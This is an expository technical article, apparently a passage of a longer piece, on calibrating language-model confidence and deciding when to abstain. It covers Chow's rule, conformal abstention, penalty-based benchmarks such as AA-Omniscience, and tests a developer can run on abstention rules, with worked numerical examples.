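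Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions about where composers were born, 800 of them correctly. A user now asks about Marta Vell, the invented composer. If the penalty is L = 3, the threshold is 75%, so a developer who relies on the model's 80% accuracy across the whole class would let it answer.

Of those questions, 750 were about composers with an encyclopedia article, and the model got 90% of them right. It got only 50% right on the 250 about composers without one. Marta Vell has no article, so the model should abstain if we judge by this narrower class. But she taught at a large conservatory, and the model was right about nine of the ten composers without an article who taught at one, so it should answer if we judge by those ten.

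Each of these rates is correct for its class, but none is the chance that the answer about Marta Vell is right. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. A narrower class resembles the question more closely but contains fewer examples. Nine right answers out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 56% to almost 100%, so the conservatory class is too small to settle which rate to use.

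A developer who has only a class-wide rate must let the model answer every question in the class or none. A score that varies between questions can separate safer questions from riskier ones, if the developer knows what each score means.

### From a score to a chance of being right

In ten replies about Marta Vell's birthplace, the model named Graz four times, and the estimated missing mass was 0.4. Neither figure is the chance that she was born in Graz. Even when most replies agree, the shared answer can be wrong roughly half the time, as in Ding's tests of GPT-4.1.

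A developer can learn how often answers with a given score are right only by testing the score on questions with known answers that were not used to design it. For each of these held-out questions, the developer records the score and whether the model's answer was right, then calculates the share of right answers at each score level. Isotonic regression is a common way to do this. It assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right, and merges neighbouring groups that break this assumption. If 100 answers with scores of 0.6 to 0.7 were right 58% of the time, and 100 with scores of 0.7 to 0.8 were right 54% of the time, it assigns 56% to both groups.

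Moon measured how much this step matters for OLMo 3 7B, an open model. The score was the probability the model gave to "correct" when asked whether its own answer was correct. Comparing the raw score with the 75% threshold gave an average of −0.89 points a question at L = 3, where abstaining every time would give 0. Mapping the score with 100 labelled questions raised the average to −0.04. With 200 questions it was +0.02, and with 2,540 it was +0.04. A few hundred labelled questions were therefore enough to avoid the loss, but the gain over always abstaining stayed small.

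### Choosing the cut-off

Suppose a developer sorts 1,000 held-out questions into three bands by the estimated missing mass of the model's sampled answers. The model is right on 90% of the 400 questions in the low band, 70% of the 300 in the middle band and 30% of the 300 in the high band. The table gives the total score for three cut-offs.

| Bands answered | Right | Wrong | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 | Score at L = 9 |
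|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low only | 360 | 40 | 320 | 240 | 0 |
| Low and middle | 570 | 130 | 440 | 180 | −600 |
| All | 660 | 340 | 320 | −360 | −2,400 |

At L = 1, the model should answer the low and middle bands. At L = 3, it should answer only the low band. At L = 9, answering even that band is no better than abstaining on everything. The best cut-off therefore depends on the penalty as well as the model.

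Chow's rule gives the same results without trying every cut-off. The model answers questions in a band if the share it gets right exceeds t, which is 50% at L = 1 and 75% at L = 3. When that share is close to t, the developer needs a fairly precise estimate of it. With 300 questions, the middle band's 70% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the case for abstaining at L = 3 is fairly strong. With 30 questions, the margin would be about 16 points, and the developer couldn't tell whether answering or abstaining was better.

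Often nobody can put a number on how bad a wrong answer is. In that case, a developer can plot the share of answers that are wrong against the share of questions the model answers, and choose a point on the curve. In this example, 10% of answers are wrong when the model answers 40% of questions, 19% when it answers 70%, and 34% when it answers all of them.

Comparing methods by their curves is also fairer than comparing them at single points, since nearly any method can reduce its errors by answering less. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) compares ways of abstaining in systems that retrieve documents. Each prompt that asked a model to say "I don't know" when unsure produced a single point, while a score based on the model's activations produced a curve. At the answer rate of the strongest prompt-based method, the activation score reduced the share of wrong answers by 19% to 53%, depending on the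 model.

### Conformal abstention

A developer may instead want a guarantee that errors will stay below some limit. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) obtain one in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* for a system that either gives one answer or abstains. They use the same family of methods that Noorani and colleagues use to build sets of answers.

The developer chooses a limit α and collects n questions with known answers. For each possible cut-off, let w be the number of those questions on which the system would give a wrong answer. The method picks the most permissive cut-off for which

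(w + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the system will get the next question wrong. If that question comes from the same population as the n labelled ones, the chance that the system answers it wrongly is at most α. This holds however poor the score is, although a poor score leads to more abstentions.

With the three bands and α = 15%, the method allows up to 149 wrong answers, so the system answers the low and middle bands and makes 130 errors. With α = 10%, the method allows up to 99, so the system answers only the low band. With α = 5% and fewer than 19 labelled questions, the test fails even with no wrong answers (w = 0), so the system has to abstain on every question.

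The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. At α = 15%, the 130 errors are 13% of the questions but 19% of the answers a user sees. The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of labelled questions the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can lead to an error rate above the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe stricter versions that hold for, say, 95% of such sets. The simplest adds a margin of √(ln(1/0.05)/(2n)), which is about 4 percentage points for 1,000 questions. With that margin, answering the middle band would no longer meet the 15% limit.

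Limiting the share of wrong answers among those given is harder. The method relies on a stricter cut-off never increasing the number of wrong answers, but a stricter cut-off can increase their share. Suppose a system answers four questions and only its highest-scoring answer is wrong. A cut-off that leaves just that answer raises the error rate from 25% to 100%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes methods for limiting this share, including one that uses upper confidence bounds on the error rate.

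A conformal cut-off also does not depend on the penalty. At L = 3, the cut-off for α = 15% scores 180 in the example, while answering only the low band scores 240. A developer who knows L should use Chow's rule, and can add a conformal limit if a contract or regulation specifies an error rate.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues sampled ten extra replies from Gemini Pro, a 2023 model, and scored its main answer by how many of them matched it. On questions about a person's schedule, which often led to long answers, they set α at 10% and calibrated on 3,200 questions. The match count gave 6.5% wrong answers and 11% abstentions, compared with 8.4% and 22% for the answer's log-probability. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores did about equally well. A program judged the long answers, and the researchers calculated that the true error rate could be up to five points higher than the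 measured one.

### When the questions change

The conformal guarantee fails if users start to ask different questions. Suppose the system answers questions in the low and middle bands, and the mix shifts so that 1,000 new questions include 100 from the low band, 800 from the middle and 100 from the high. It now makes 250 errors, well above the limit of 150. Chow's rule would still work after this change, because the chance of being right within each band is the same as before. It would also fail if those chances changed, for example because the middle band filled up with questions about events after the model's training.

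Moon's results include a failure of this second sort. At L = 3, a mapping fitted on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, let the models answer 29% of the questions and scored worse than abstaining on every question. A mapping fitted on PopQA was conservative when applied to TriviaQA, and still scored well at L = 1. A developer who can't match the labelled questions to the users' questions should therefore make the labelled ones harder.

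*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested several abstention rules on medical and mathematical questions arranged in 16 deliberately unfavourable orders. A fixed threshold exceeded its error limit in 14 of them. Standard conformal risk control exceeded the limit in four and abstained on every question in nine. The paper's own method, designed to stay within the limit at every point in a stream of questions, never exceeded it, but also abstained on every question in nine orders. These are worst cases, and the tests assumed that a program could check every answer reliably, which is seldom possible for facts about obscure people.

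### Tests that state the penalty

Developers have little reason to build any of this if the main benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues proposed "open-rubric" scoring, in which the prompt states how answers will be scored. Their SimpleQA experiment, whose code they published as *Reproducing the experiments*, used thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

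The experiment also included a consistency check that compares two answers to the same question and abstains if they disagree. The check is bound to discard some right answers along with the wrong ones. For example, if a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, the check might withhold 30 of its answers, 6 right and 24 wrong.

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Score without the check | Score with the check |
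|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −100 | −34 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −400 | −190 |

If the check withholds r right answers and w wrong ones, the score changes by Lw − r. With no penalty, this change can never be positive, so a ranking by accuracy puts the more careful system lower. With a penalty, the check raises the score whenever the share of right answers among those it withholds is below t. Here that share is 20%, so the check raises the score at any threshold above 0.2. The invented model still scores below zero at L = 3 because only 63% of its remaining answers are right. The check does not catch wrong answers that a model repeats.

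The four real models also scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9 without the check. The SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues report for the older gpt-5-thinking-mini show roughly how much more selective they would have to be. To break even at L = 3 while keeping all its right answers, that model would have to cut its wrong answers from 26% of the questions to about 7%, turning nearly three-quarters of its errors into abstentions. At L = 9, it would have to cut them to 2.4%.

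A model can miss that target because it overestimates its chance of being right, or because it doesn't apply the threshold to its estimate. Moon tested the second possibility on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters by stating in the prompt the probability that an answer was correct. The models' decisions still barely depended on the threshold. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91% at L = 3. With that line included, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. A high abstention rate can therefore result from the wording of the prompt rather than the stakes.

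Larger models can be just as unresponsive. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, prompted ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 and found that abstention hardly changed. Kalai and colleagues, however, saw abstention increase in their four models. The prompts may explain some of the difference, because Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold itself, while a model given only a penalty has to calculate the threshold from it.

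### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't follow the rule, a separate program can apply it. Wang and colleagues asked each model for its confidence, then used a program to show or withhold the answer accordingly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 and above. With scores scaled to make different penalties comparable, GPT-5-mini rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17.

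The paper takes the improvement as evidence that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to use it. But all ten scores remained below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. The program used the stated confidence without recalibrating it, even though it was far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points.

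Moon first mapped the score, then compared an outside threshold with the "I abstain" instruction on 500 questions. The table gives averages for the 12 small models.

| Penalty L | Answer rate, outside threshold | Points per question | Answer rate, instruction | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 0.18 | 7% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.05 | 9% | 0.03 |
| 9 | 4% | 0.01 | 8% | −0.05 |

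The outside threshold changed with the penalty, by design, and was clearly better at L = 1, but at L = 3 the difference was too small to be sure of. A perfect rule, which answers exactly the questions the model gets right, would get about 0.47 at every penalty. Most of the possible benefit therefore depends on improving the score the threshold is applied to rather than the threshold itself.

A model can also be trained to abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) used the penalty scoring as the reward in reinforcement learning. Different penalties produced models with different degrees of caution, but separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than a single model told which penalty applied. Moon trained OLMo 3 to follow stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more.

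### What current models score

Few widely used benchmarks penalise wrong answers. One that does is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to L = 1. At its launch in November 2025, leading models scored slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

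Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting now has the best net score (67) and accuracy (79%) on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Models have improved a great deal in a year, even though the questions are now harder. They score almost the same on the public questions as on the private ones, so there is little sign that they have simply learned the published answers.

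The two figures for Claude Fable 5.2 imply that about 12% of its replies were wrong and that it abstained or answered partially on about 9%. The same replies would score 0.43 points a question at L = 3 but −0.29 at L = 9, where one error loses as many points as nine right answers gain. At that penalty, even the leading model would do better to abstain on the entire test.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", defined as wrong answers divided by all replies that are not right, including partial answers and abstentions. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is about 57%. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8%. A small model can have a low rate without knowing much. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori, where a model that knows no Māori can say so, while one that knows a little has to judge whether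 it knows enough to answer.

Withholding right answers can also lower this rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its rate is 20/50, or 40%. If it also withholds 20 of its right answers, the rate falls to 20/70, or 29%, although the model makes as many errors as before and is less useful.

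The company's overall index of model quality gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. For a model with Claude Fable 5.2's figures, replacing abstentions with right answers on 1% of the questions would raise accuracy from 79% to 80% but also raise the hallucination rate from 57% to 60%, so the index would fall very slightly. The net score does not have this flaw, so it is the better of the two for comparing how well models abstain.

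### Checking a rule before relying on it

A developer should first compare the new rule with two simple alternatives, the log-probability of the answer and the share of sampled replies that agree with it. All the rules should be compared at the same answer rate. Moon's mapped score looked much better than the "I abstain" instruction at L = 1, mostly because it answered more questions. When both answered the same number, there was no clear difference in accuracy. Any method based on singletons or activations should pass the same test.

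The next step is to test rare and common subjects separately, because a low overall error rate can hide a high error rate on one group. Suppose a system gives wrong answers to 2% of 900 questions about well-known people and 60% of 100 questions about obscure ones. Its overall error rate is 7.8%, which satisfies a 10% limit, even though it gives wrong answers to most questions about obscure people. Common subjects need their own test because errors about famous people are more often the kind that Cheang and colleagues found hard to detect.

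The developer should then count needless refusals, which are abstentions on questions the model would have answered correctly. This requires making the model answer every test question, including those on which it would normally abstain. Under the "I abstain" instruction, OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of Moon's 500 questions. When it had to answer those 483, it got about 155 (32%) right.

Not every needless refusal is a mistake. In the three-band example at L = 3, abstaining on the middle and high bands withholds 300 right answers, but it also prevents 300 wrong ones, each of which counts three times as much as a right one. A needless refusal is a mistake when the mapped chance of being right was above the threshold. The version of OLMo 3 that Moon trained to follow thresholds often made this mistake. At t = 0.75, it abstained on about 94% of the right answers that the original model would have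 given with a mapped chance above 75%.

The developer should repeat all these tests whenever the model or its instructions change. Across four families of open models, Moon found that preference training raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about nine points while accuracy barely changed. A mapping fitted before that training would therefore overestimate the chance that an answer is correct after it. Small changes to a prompt can matter even more. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the specially trained model's answer rate at t = 0.75 from 1% to over 90%.

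A model that is given search also needs a new mapping. It can answer questions its training corpus never covered by reading a web page, so a count of facts in that corpus no longer predicts its errors well. Agreement between replies can also mislead, because ten replies based on the same mistaken page will probably all agree. The labelled questions for the new mapping should therefore include some for which the search returns a wrong or irrelevant page.
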